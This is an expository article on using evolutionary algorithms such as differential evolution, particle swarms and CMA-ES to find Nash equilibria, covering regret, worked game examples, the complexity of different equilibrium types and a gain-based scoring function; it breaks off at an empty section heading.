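# Evolutionary algorithms for finding equilibria in games with many players and strategies

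## Games, equilibria and evolutionary search

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that nobody gains by changing only their own. Economists use equilibria to analyse auctions and to design labour markets, such as the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates with hospitals (Holt and Roth, 2004, *The Nash equilibrium*). Small games can be solved by hand. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) worked out a simplified three-player poker game this way and remarked that anything much more complex might be feasible only with approximate computation.

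Evolutionary algorithms search for approximate solutions by keeping a population of candidates, varying them at random and retaining the better ones.

### Games, strategies and regret

A finite game, in Nash's definition, has a set of players, a finite set of options for each player (the *pure strategies*), and a payoff to each player for every combination of those options. These payoffs form the *payoff table*, which grows very quickly with the number of players. Matching pennies is a small example. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

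| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, such as heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. A *strategy profile* assigns one strategy to each player, and most of the algorithms in this literature evolve profiles. A player's payoff at a mixed profile is the average of that player's payoffs in the table, each weighted by the probability that the players, randomising independently, choose that combination of pure strategies. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and player 2's is the negative of that.

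A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, a profile s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ open to that player,

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s*₋ᵢ stands for what everybody else plays. Holt and Roth put it as an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies simultaneously, nobody would want to reconsider.

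Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. When the coins match, player 2 wants to turn one over, and when they differ, player 1 does. If player 1 shows heads more than half the time, player 2's best reply is always to show tails, but then player 1 should never show heads, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out the other unequal mixtures and leaves only p = q = 1/2, where heads and tails both give each player an expected payoff of 0. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

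Computers often find only approximate equilibria, and this is sometimes unavoidable. In Nash's poker game, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, which no finite decimal can represent exactly. *Regret* measures the error. A player's regret at a profile is the most that player could gain by changing strategy alone. Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so no mixture beats the best pure strategy, and regret can be computed by checking each pure strategy in turn.

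Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.5. Player 1 expects 0 whatever they do, so their regret is 0. Player 2 could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, which wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4. Player 2 therefore has a regret of 0.2, even though they are the one mixing correctly. An *ε-equilibrium* is a profile at which no player's regret exceeds ε, so this is a 0.2-equilibrium. Some authors average regret over the players, which would give 0.1 here. Below, ε means the largest regret.

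### A three-player game with nine equilibria

Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, but many games have several, and a method may find only some of them. McKelvey and McLennan (1996) give a small example in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*. Pavlidis, Parsopoulos and Vrahatis (2005) used it as Test Problem 4 of their six benchmarks in *Computing Nash equilibria through computational intelligence methods*. The game has three players with two pure strategies each: s11 and s12 for player 1, s21 and s22 for player 2, and s31 and s32 for player 3. Four of the eight strategy combinations have nonzero payoffs.

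| Combination | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| s11, s21, s31 | 9, 8, 12 |
| s12, s22, s31 | 9, 8, 2 |
| s11, s22, s32 | 3, 4, 6 |
| s12, s21, s32 | 3, 4, 4 |
| any other | 0, 0, 0 |

Take s11, s21, s31. Only three lone switches between pure strategies are possible:

- Player 1 moves to s12 and gets 0 instead of 9.
- Player 2 moves to s22 and gets 0 instead of 8.
- Player 3 moves to s32 and gets 0 instead of 12.

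Any player who switches alone gets a lower payoff, so the profile is an equilibrium. The other three combinations with positive payoffs are equilibria for the same reason. Any two of the four differ in exactly two players' choices, so a switch by one player always leads to a zero cell. The zero cells are not equilibria, because from each one any player can move alone to a positive payoff.

The remaining five equilibria are mixed. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of s11, s21 and s31. A player will mix only if both pure strategies pay the same, and McKelvey and McLennan reduce that condition to one equation per player:

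- Player 1: (6q − 3)(4r − 1) = 0
- Player 2: (12r − 4)(2p − 1) = 0
- Player 3: (8p − 2)(3q − 1) = 0

Each left-hand side is the advantage of that player's first strategy over their second. If all three players mix, the equations have exactly two solutions. If one player plays a pure strategy, the other two players' equations must still hold, but the left-hand side for the player with the pure strategy only has to have the right sign. This case gives three more equilibria. The full list follows.

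| p | q | r | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9, 8, 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9, 8, 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3, 4, 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2.25, 2.75, 3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.67, 2.67, 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.5, 2.67, 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2.25, 2.5, 2.67 |

A game of this size can have at most nine equilibria if all of them are regular (roughly, isolated and robust to small changes in the payoffs), according to *Sample games* in the documentation for Gambit, a free game theory software package. The payoffs are worth checking before reproducing the table, because different versions exist. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) loads a Gambit file with the same name as the one Pavlidis and colleagues cite, but in that file player 3 earns 6 instead of 4 at s12, s21, s32. With a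 payoff of 6, the four pure equilibria stay the same, but the two in which everyone mixes move to (0.4, 0.5, 0.33) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.25), so a correct solver's results can differ from the table above.

### Why an equilibrium is not an ordinary optimum

An ordinary optimisation problem has one function to maximise, while a game has one per player, and each player controls only some of the variables. Adding the payoffs into a single function does not remove this difficulty. In matching pennies the sum is 0 at every profile, so every profile maximises it. In the three-player game, maximising the sum would find the equilibrium with a total payoff of 29 but miss the other eight.

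In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome with the largest total payoff is not an equilibrium. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria*, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Nash's paper contains a harsher example, in which one outcome gives both players 1 but the only equilibrium gives both −1. A player who deviates alone from the first outcome gets 10, and the other loses 10.

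These equilibria are not Pareto efficient, to use the standard term. The literature on evolutionary search tends to call a Pareto-efficient profile a *Pareto equilibrium*, as *Meta-Rationality in Normal Form Games* (Dumitrescu, Lung and Mihoc, 2010) does. No change to such a profile can make one player better off without making another worse off. The name is misleading, because a player may still gain by deviating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, every pure profile except the Nash equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium. In matching pennies every profile is one, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The three-player game has only one, the profile paying 9, 8 and 12, which is also a Nash equilibrium. Each of the game's other eight Nash equilibria leaves at least one player worse off than this profile does, and nobody better off.

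Equilibrium search therefore needs a target other than payoff. Pavlidis and colleagues minimise a function of the players' possible gains from deviating, which is zero at every Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. This turns the search into ordinary minimisation, but all nine equilibria of Test Problem 4 score zero, so the function does not distinguish the equilibrium with payoffs of 9, 8 and 12 from the one with payoffs of 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33.

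### The evolutionary loop

The steps of the loop are initialise, score, select, recombine, mutate and replace. In the three-player game, a candidate is a triple (p, q, r). Its score, or *fitness*, is its largest regret, so lower values are better.

Initialisation draws a population of such triples at random. Suppose it includes (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.9). A player's regret is the advantage of their better pure strategy times the probability they put on the worse one. The three players' regrets are 0.32, 0.70 and 2.18 for (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), and 2.50, 0.14 and 0.48 for (0.6, 0.9, 0.9). Each triple's score is its largest regret, so the scores are 2.18 and 2.50. If the rest of the population does worse, selection makes these two the parents.

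Recombination builds a child from pieces of both parents. Taking p from (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and the rest from (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which scores 0.88 and beats both parents because it combines the better values from each. Mutation then makes a small random change. Raising r to 0.95 lowers the score to 0.67. Raising p to 0.95 instead would have moved the child closer to the equilibrium at (1, 1, 1) but worsened its score to 0.95, since player 3 would then have more to gain from s31. So even in a game this small, the score can rise as the child gets closer to an equilibrium. Replacement puts the child in place of a weaker member, and the loop returns to scoring. This population would probably cluster around (1, 1, 1), while another random start could lead to a different equilibrium.

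For Test Problem 4, Pavlidis and colleagues gave two of their methods a population of ten and up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run once the score reached 10⁻⁸. Variation could produce numbers that were not valid probabilities, so they rescaled each candidate to a valid profile for scoring only. They left the original numbers in the population because writing the rescaled versions back made the candidates too alike too soon, and the search stalled.

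Four families of algorithm recur in this literature, and they differ mostly in how they produce new candidates.

*Genetic algorithms* follow the loop most closely. *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (2009) studies markets in which firms choose how much to produce. It applies selection, crossover (recombination) and mutation to a separate population for each firm.

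*Evolution strategies*, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed, recombine several parents and add a normally distributed random vector. The next generation is either the best of the offspring or the best of parents and offspring together. CMA-ES, the version Pavlidis and colleagues ran, also adapts the shape of the random vector's distribution so that mutation favours the directions of steps that succeeded in earlier generations.

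*Differential evolution*, due to Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price, takes its mutations from the population itself. In one common form the new vector is

V = X₁ + Q(X₂ − X₃),

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are three randomly chosen members and Q is a constant, 0.7 in the 2005 experiments. The algorithm mixes V with an existing member, coordinate by coordinate, and the result replaces that member only if it scores better. As the population draws together the differences shrink, and the steps shrink with them.

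*Particle swarm optimisation* is evolutionary mostly by association. Its model is the flocking of birds, and it has no parents and no replacement. Each candidate is a particle with a position X and a velocity V, and it remembers the best position it has visited. In every round

V ← χ[V + c₁r₁(B − X) + c₂r₂(G − X)], then X ← X + V,

where B is the particle's own best position, G is the best that any particle has found, r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and the constants χ, c₁ and c₂ set how hard the two memories pull.

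### Two meanings of "evolutionary"

Game theory already had an evolutionary branch with a different purpose. Evolutionary game theory grew out of biology and is used to study which behaviour survives. It treats a mixed strategy as a population, so "heads with probability 0.6" means that 60 percent of the animals show heads. Holt and Roth explain that payoffs stand for changes in the animals' fitness. The model describes how the shares shift over time, without assuming that anybody reasons. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* applies this approach to games with an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome would.

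In a search algorithm, the population consists of candidate answers, often whole strategy profiles, and the programmer chooses how to score their fitness. The population is not meant to model how the players behave, so the programmer may freely change the rules of reproduction to find equilibria faster. In standard biological models of matching pennies, the shares of the population playing each strategy can circle around half and half forever without settling. That is a legitimate finding about the population, but a search algorithm that did the same would have failed to find the equilibrium.

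Evolutionary game theory and evolutionary search share enough vocabulary that some authors conflate them. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) introduces its methods by describing evolutionary game theory and computational search together as flexible tools for computing equilibria. But both methods it presents, a coevolutionary genetic algorithm and a particle swarm with local refinement, are search algorithms.

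## Choosing a target: how hard each kind of equilibrium is to find

"Solving" a game can mean finding one equilibrium, finding one with a particular property (such as a minimum payoff for every player), finding all of them, or proving that a list of them is complete. Each of these is harder with three players than with two. An evolutionary algorithm can attempt the first three but cannot prove that a list is complete, because it may have missed some equilibria even when it stops finding new ones.

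Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the input, which here is the payoff table. They call a problem tractable if the time is *polynomial*, growing no faster than some fixed power of that size. Pure equilibria are easy to find by this standard, because an algorithm can go through the table cell by cell and check whether any player gains by switching strategy alone. But with ten players and ten strategies each, the table has 10¹⁰ cells, and each cell takes up to 90 checks.

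Some games are given as a short program that computes payoffs instead of a payoff table. *Supermodular* games, in which a player who raises their own choice gives the others reason to raise theirs, always have a pure equilibrium. But Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one from such a program would break a range of cryptographic assumptions at once (*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*).

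### Finding one mixed equilibrium

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so the difficulty lies only in locating it. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of search problems, PPAD, for one family of such cases. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, works like this:

1. Take a network whose points are all the strings of m bits. For m = 100 there are about 10³⁰ points, far too many to write down.
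2. Two short programs describe the arrows. Given a point, one program computes the next point and the other computes the previous one. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops.
3. One given point has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line.
4. The network is finite, so that line must stop somewhere. The task is to find its end, or any other point where a line starts or stops.

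Walking along the line always succeeds, but it may take about 2ᵐ steps. For two-player games, the Lemke–Howson algorithm (1964) walks along such a line, made up of profiles that satisfy all but one of the equilibrium conditions, and stops when the last condition holds too. On some games the walk is exponentially long.

Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*. This means an algorithm can quickly convert any game into an End-of-Line network whose line ends give an approximate equilibrium, and any such network into a game whose approximate equilibria give a line end. A fast method for either problem would therefore give a fast method for the other and for everything else in PPAD.

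Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for an ε that shrinks exponentially as the game grows. Chen, Deng and Teng strengthened it to an ε that shrinks only polynomially, according to the history in *Pure-Circuit* (2022), and their proof needs just two players. The approximate problem remains in PPAD for any number of players, even in games written as trees of successive moves. Etessami proved this in 2021, and *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) starts from that theorem.

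PPAD-completeness is strong evidence of difficulty, but not proof. Proving that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm would also show that P differs from NP, which is still open. Much of the evidence comes from cryptography. Batziou and colleagues list a dozen or so constructions of hard PPAD problems, including a 2026 one by Choudhuri that rests on a lattice problem called Short Integer Solution. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos still qualified their conclusions with "unless PPAD = P" in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (October 2026).

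### Exact equilibria and misleadingly small regrets

Exact solutions are not a major obstacle in two-player games. Once we know which pure strategies each player uses, the indifference conditions are linear in the other player's probabilities. If the payoffs are rational numbers, at least one equilibrium has rational probabilities too.

With three players, each player faces the product of two opponents' probabilities, and the equations can have irrational roots. Suppose three players each choose *safe* or *risky*. Safe always pays 0. Risky pays 1, unless both of the others also choose it, in which case it pays −1. If each opponent plays risky with probability x, the expected payoff from risky is

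(1 − x²) − x² = 1 − 2x².

Players mix only if this is zero, so the one equilibrium in which all three behave alike has x = 1/√2, about 0.707. (The game also has rational equilibria in which the players behave differently.)

In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (2010), Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for a class they named FIXP, which contains the fixed-point problems of functions built from arithmetic, maxima and minima. Even approximating a single probability in some exact equilibrium to within a constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem not known to be in NP at the time.

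The reason is that a small ε does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby. Suppose ten players each choose *in* or *out*, and each receives 1 if all ten choose *in* and 0 otherwise. If every player tosses a fair coin, switching to *in* for certain would raise a player's expected payoff from 1/1024 to 1/512, so every regret is about 0.001. But in an exact equilibrium, either all ten players are in for certain or at least two are out for certain, because *in* is strictly better for any player whose opponents all have some chance of being in. The coin-tossing profile therefore differs from every exact equilibrium by 1/2 in at least two players' probabilities. With 27 players, its regret falls below 10⁻⁸, and a search that stopped at that threshold would accept it.

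Small regrets can also be this misleading in games with only three players. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that the equilibrium conditions of a three-player game can encode repeated squaring, and squaring 1/2 ten times gives 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. In the resulting games, ε may have to be doubly exponentially small before it implies that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. If an evolutionary algorithm reports a small ε, no player can gain much by deviating. That is often what a user wants to know, but the strategies may still be far from any equilibrium.

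### Larger errors and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A user might settle for a cruder answer, with an ε that stays fixed as the game grows. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every profile is at worst a 1-equilibrium. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best polynomial-time guarantee is then about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. A 2008 construction converts a guarantee of α for k players into one of 1/(2 − α) for k + 1 players. Applied repeatedly to the three-player result, it gives 0.67 for four players, 0.75 for five and 0.89 for ten. These are worst cases, and real games are often much easier, but a guarantee of 0.89 is only slightly better than the 1 that any profile achieves.

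Finding an approximate equilibrium takes longer as the allowed error ε shrinks. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with N strategies per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² of them. Their proof samples that many strategies from each player's side of an exact equilibrium and has the player mix them in the proportions drawn. Trying all such small mixtures takes time N^O((log N)/ε²), which is more than polynomial but well short of exponential. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, (ln N)/ε² is about 690, so the method is mostly of theoretical interest.

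The proofs that no much faster method exists assume a conjecture called *ETH for PPAD*, which holds that End-of-Line takes time 2ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the length of the two programs. Under this assumption, Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some fixed ε the two-player problem needs time of roughly N^(log N). Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) extended the bound to errors that shrink as the game grows, and the bound nearly matches the running time of the 2003 method. Golowich also assumed a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which says roughly that End-of-Line problems remain hard when a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints. OpenAI announced a proof of that conjecture in September 2026, which would leave ETH for PPAD as the only assumption. However, *Exploring the Tractability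 Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still lists PCP for PPAD as a hypothesis. Assuming only ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues showed that for every fixed ε below 1 there is some number of players at which polynomial time is no longer enough, even if a fixed fraction of the players may ignore the ε limit.

ETH for PPAD is easily confused with the original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026 with algorithms that take time 2^O(n log log n / √log n) on n variables. Deng and colleagues point out that this does not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because savings of that size fit within the logarithmic factors the conjecture already allows. The two conjectures were always separate. The usual route from 3-SAT to such bounds needs a PCP theorem,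 which PPAD lacked, as Rubinstein explained in *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017). PPAD-completeness does not depend on either conjecture.

Some results on approximate equilibria did assume the refuted hypothesis. They concern two-player ε-equilibria that must also satisfy a constraint, such as a total payoff close to the best possible. Their proofs turn a formula with n variables into a game with about 2^√n strategies, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the game would solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps. The 2026 algorithms are much slower than that. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on the older and weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for every constant δ > 0. A running time of 2^√n would violate it, so it still implies that these constrained problems have no polynomial-time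 algorithm.

### Finding an equilibrium with a given property

A search may aim to determine whether a game has a second equilibrium, or one that gives every player a payoff of at least h. In the three-player game with nine equilibria, only the equilibrium with payoffs 9, 8 and 12 gives every player at least 4. A search that found only the other eight would wrongly suggest that no equilibrium meets this threshold.

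For two players, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that both questions are NP-complete. A "yes" answer has a short certificate, the pure strategies that each player uses, which can be checked by linear programming. No known method avoids searching through exponentially many certificates in the worst case.

With three or more players, that certificate no longer suffices, because it leaves a system of polynomial equations to solve. The questions become complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, written ∃R. This is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. The questions belong to ∃R because the equilibrium conditions and the demand "at least h for everyone" form such a list. Proving completeness is harder and requires showing that any polynomial system can be encoded as a three-player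 game. Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas included both questions in their 2016 catalogue of such results. ∃R contains NP and may well be larger.

Marie Louisa Tølbøll Berthelsen and Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen proved in 2019 that two problems relevant to evolutionary search are ∃R-complete for games with three or more players. One is deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto efficient. The other is deciding whether it has a *strong* Nash equilibrium, from which no group can deviate together so that every member gains. They also corrected an earlier claim that the second problem was only NP-complete. Strong equilibria often don't exist. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because both players gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation.

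Pareto equilibria on their own are much easier to find if any one will do. The cell of the payoff table with the largest total payoff is always a Pareto equilibrium, even when players can use mixed strategies, because the total payoff of a mixed profile is a weighted average of the cells' totals and cannot exceed the largest total.

### Finding all of them and proving that none is missing

Sometimes a game has too many equilibria to list. Suppose two players each name one of N items, and each receives 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For every non-empty set of items, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose evenly from that set, so the game has 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a million for twenty. Adding players has a similar effect. McKelvey and McLennan proved in 1997 that, in games with n players and two strategies each, the largest possible number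 of regular equilibria in which every player mixes equals the number of ways to shuffle n objects so that none stays in place. This maximum is 2 for three players, which the nine-equilibrium game attains, and 1,334,961 for ten.

Proving that a list of equilibria is complete means showing that no other equilibrium exists. As with showing that a game has no second equilibrium, there is no obvious short certificate for this. The direct method is to go through every combination of sets of pure strategies, one set per player, and rule out further equilibria in each. Two players with ten strategies each have 1,023², or about a million, combinations, and each is a linear problem. Adding a third player with ten strategies gives 1.07 billion combinations, each a system of polynomial equations. Solvers that do this carefully exist for small games. Restarting an evolutionary algorithm many times takes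 less computation, but the runs can keep returning the same equilibria.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Evolutionary stability, a concept from biology, is a more demanding target. It applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, in a large population of residents who all use it, every type of mutant with a different strategy does worse than the residents when sufficiently rare. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it, but some strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in this way are not evolutionarily stable.

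A three-player, two-strategy test game in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows the difference. If both opponents play strategy 1 with probability x, strategy 1 earns −2(2x − 1)(3x − 1) more than strategy 2. This advantage is zero at x = 1/3 and x = 1/2, so both are equilibria, but of the two only 1/2 is stable. Just above 1/3 the advantage is positive, so strategy 1 spreads and the population drifts away, whereas just above 1/2 it is negative and the population drifts back. There is also a stable equilibrium at x = 0, where everybody plays strategy 2 and a lone user of strategy 1 would earn 2 less.

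The formal test for a stable strategy in a three-player game has up to three stages. Residents must do better than the mutant when both opponents are residents. If they tie, residents must do better when one opponent is a mutant. If they tie again, residents must do better when both opponents are mutants. A stable strategy may not exist. For example, rock-paper-scissors has none when a tie gives each player 2/3 and a win gives 1.

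Deciding whether a two-player game has an evolutionarily stable strategy is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class above NP. It requires determining whether some strategy resists every mutant, and checking even one candidate means searching for a mutant that could invade it. The problem is harder still with more players. Computing a candidate's fitness for this target would therefore mean solving a difficult optimisation problem.

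Ganzfried's algorithm, the first to find evolutionarily stable strategies in games with three or more players, is not an evolutionary algorithm. For each set of pure strategies, it uses Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to find a symmetric equilibrium that mixes exactly those strategies. It then searches the same set for another equilibrium as far as possible from those already found, and repeats this until the optimiser's upper bound shows that any remaining equilibrium is within a small distance of a known one. It then tests whether a mutant can invade each equilibrium, starting with pure mutants because they are quick to test. In 100 random three-player games with eight strategies, pure mutants eliminated 1,167 of the 1,482 equilibria found. In total, 258 equilibria passed every test, and four of the games had no stable strategy. A full run at this size averaged 15 seconds on a laptop.

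The resulting list is complete only up to numerical tolerances. The method can miss equilibria that use a strategy with probability below 0.0001, it merges those within 0.001 of each other, and it does not test mutants within 0.01 of the resident. When a game has a continuum of equilibria, it returns separated representatives. The method also relies on symmetry to keep the search small. Eight strategies give 255 sets to examine, however many players there are. Without symmetry, each player could use a different set, so three players would have about 16.6 million combinations. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025), a companion paper, adapts the approach to two-player games with hidden information. In a signalling game about cancer cells, the adapted method found all seven symmetric equilibria and identified the three stable ones.

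### The kinds compared

In the table, "hard" refers to the worst case, and sizes refer to the payoff table.

| Kind | Does one always exist? | How to check a candidate | How hard is the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | No (matching pennies) | Try every lone switch | One pass through the table, which may itself be enormous |
| Mixed Nash | Yes, in every finite game | Compute each player's regret | PPAD-complete for small ε; FIXP-complete if exact, with three or more players; a second one, or one paying everyone at least h, is NP-complete to decide for two players and ∃R-complete for more |
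| Pareto | Yes | Look for a profile that is better for someone and worse for nobody | One is easy (the largest total payoff); the whole set is much harder |
| Strong Nash | No (prisoner's dilemma) | Test joint deviations by every group, of which ten players form 1,023 | Existence is ∃R-complete with three or more players |
| Evolutionarily stable | No (rock-paper-scissors, if ties pay 2/3) | Search for a mutant that can invade | Existence is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for two players and harder for more |

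## Scoring a strategy profile by how much players could gain

An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate with a single number. Pavlidis and colleagues used the function from Richard McKelvey's *A Liapunov Function for Nash Equilibria* (1998), which is built from the players' possible gains. A Liapunov function is, roughly, a quantity that is never negative and is zero only where a system can come to rest, which in this case is at the Nash equilibria.

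### From possible gains to a score

The score of a profile s, written v(s), takes four steps.

1. For every player i and every pure strategy j open to that player, compute the gain from switching to it: zᵢⱼ = uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s).
2. Replace negative gains by zero: gᵢⱼ = max(zᵢⱼ, 0).
3. Square each gᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the squares over all players and all their pure strategies: v(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ².

At a Nash equilibrium no player gains by switching, so every gᵢⱼ is zero and so is v. Conversely, if v(s) = 0, every gᵢⱼ is zero, because a sum of squares is zero only if every term is. No pure strategy then gives any player a higher payoff than they already get. Since no mixed strategy does better than the best pure strategy, s is an equilibrium.

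In the three-player game with nine equilibria, suppose each player plays both strategies with probability 1/2. Players 1 and 2 each get the same payoff from both of their strategies, so neither can gain by switching. Player 3 gets 3.5 from s31 and 2.5 from s32, an average of 3, and would gain 0.5 by switching to s31, so v = 0.5² = 0.25. At (s11, s21, s32), all three players get 0, and switching alone would give them 3, 4 and 12 respectively, so v = 9 + 16 + 144 = 169. At the pure equilibrium (s11, s21, s31), v = 0.

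Squaring removes the kink in the score where each gain crosses zero, so v is differentiable and gradient methods can use it too. It also puts v in squared units of payoff. If the largest regret at a profile is ε, v is at least ε², because the player with that regret contributes at least that much. The threshold of 10⁻⁸ that Pavlidis and colleagues set for v therefore guarantees only that no regret exceeds 10⁻⁴. In the game where everyone must choose *in* to be paid, the coin-tossing profile passes this threshold with 16 players. If the same threshold applied to regret, it would take 27.

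The score also depends on how the game is written down. If the payoff table listed s31 under two names, player 3's gain from it would count twice, even though the game itself would be the same.

### One step of differential evolution

For this game, Pavlidis and colleagues stored each candidate as six numbers, one per pure strategy. To score a candidate, they took the absolute value of each number and divided it by the sum of that player's absolute values. This gives valid probabilities unless all of a player's numbers are zero.

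Each member of the population takes a turn as the *target*, which a new profile may replace. Suppose the target is the half-and-half profile, with its score of 0.25, and the algorithm draws three other members at random, A, B and C. The mutant is A + 0.7(B − C).

| | s11 | s12 | s21 | s22 | s31 | s32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
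| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mutant | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Trial | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | −0.12 |

The trial vector takes each number from the mutant with probability 0.9 and from the target otherwise. In this example, only the number for s12 comes from the target. Rescaling gives player 1 probabilities of 0.53/1.03 = 0.515 and 0.485, leaves player 2 at 0.5 each, and gives player 3 1.12/1.24 = 0.903 and 0.097. Player 1 is then indifferent. Player 2 could gain 0.100 by switching to s21, and player 3 could gain 0.102 by switching to s31, so v is about 0.020. This is lower than the target's 0.25, so the trial vector replaces the target.

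The new member is close to the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 toss fair coins and player 3 always plays s31. B and C differed mostly in player 3's numbers, so the step mostly changed those numbers.

Pavlidis and colleagues tried six formulas for the mutant, some of which start from the best member instead of a random one. The formulas that used the best member generally did better, and the one that added two differences to a random member sometimes found no equilibrium.

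### How particle swarms and CMA-ES differ

Unlike a member in differential evolution, a particle moves in every round, even to a worse position, but it remembers the best position it has found. Pavlidis and colleagues used two versions. One multiplies the whole velocity by 0.729 in every round and gives the pull toward each remembered best position a strength of 2.05. The other multiplies only the old velocity, by a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the first three quarters of the run, so that the swarm explores widely at first and settles later. Both versions keep the raw numbers between −1 and 1, because otherwise the velocities could grow without limit.

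In every generation, CMA-ES replaces all its candidates with new ones drawn around a single central point, ranks them by v, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half. When searching over six numbers, its standard settings give nine candidates, and the best four are averaged with weights of about 49, 28, 16 and 7 percent. CMA-ES lengthens its steps when successive moves of the centre point the same way and shortens them when the moves cancel out.

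On the three-player game with random restarts, CMA-ES needed on average 3,194 evaluations of v per distinct equilibrium found. The swarm needed 7,455 with the fixed multiplier and 40,459 with the falling weight, while differential evolution needed between 6,281 and 37,831, depending on the formula. Pavlidis and colleagues attribute CMA-ES's lower number of evaluations to its smaller population. That fits their five-player game, where the other methods had 50 members, but in this game they had ten and CMA-ES had nine. The way CMA-ES adapts its steps probably explains more of the difference here.

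Apart from one of the six mutation formulas, these methods use v only to determine which of two candidates scores lower. Outside that formula, replacing v with its square root would change only the stopping threshold.

### Keeping candidates valid

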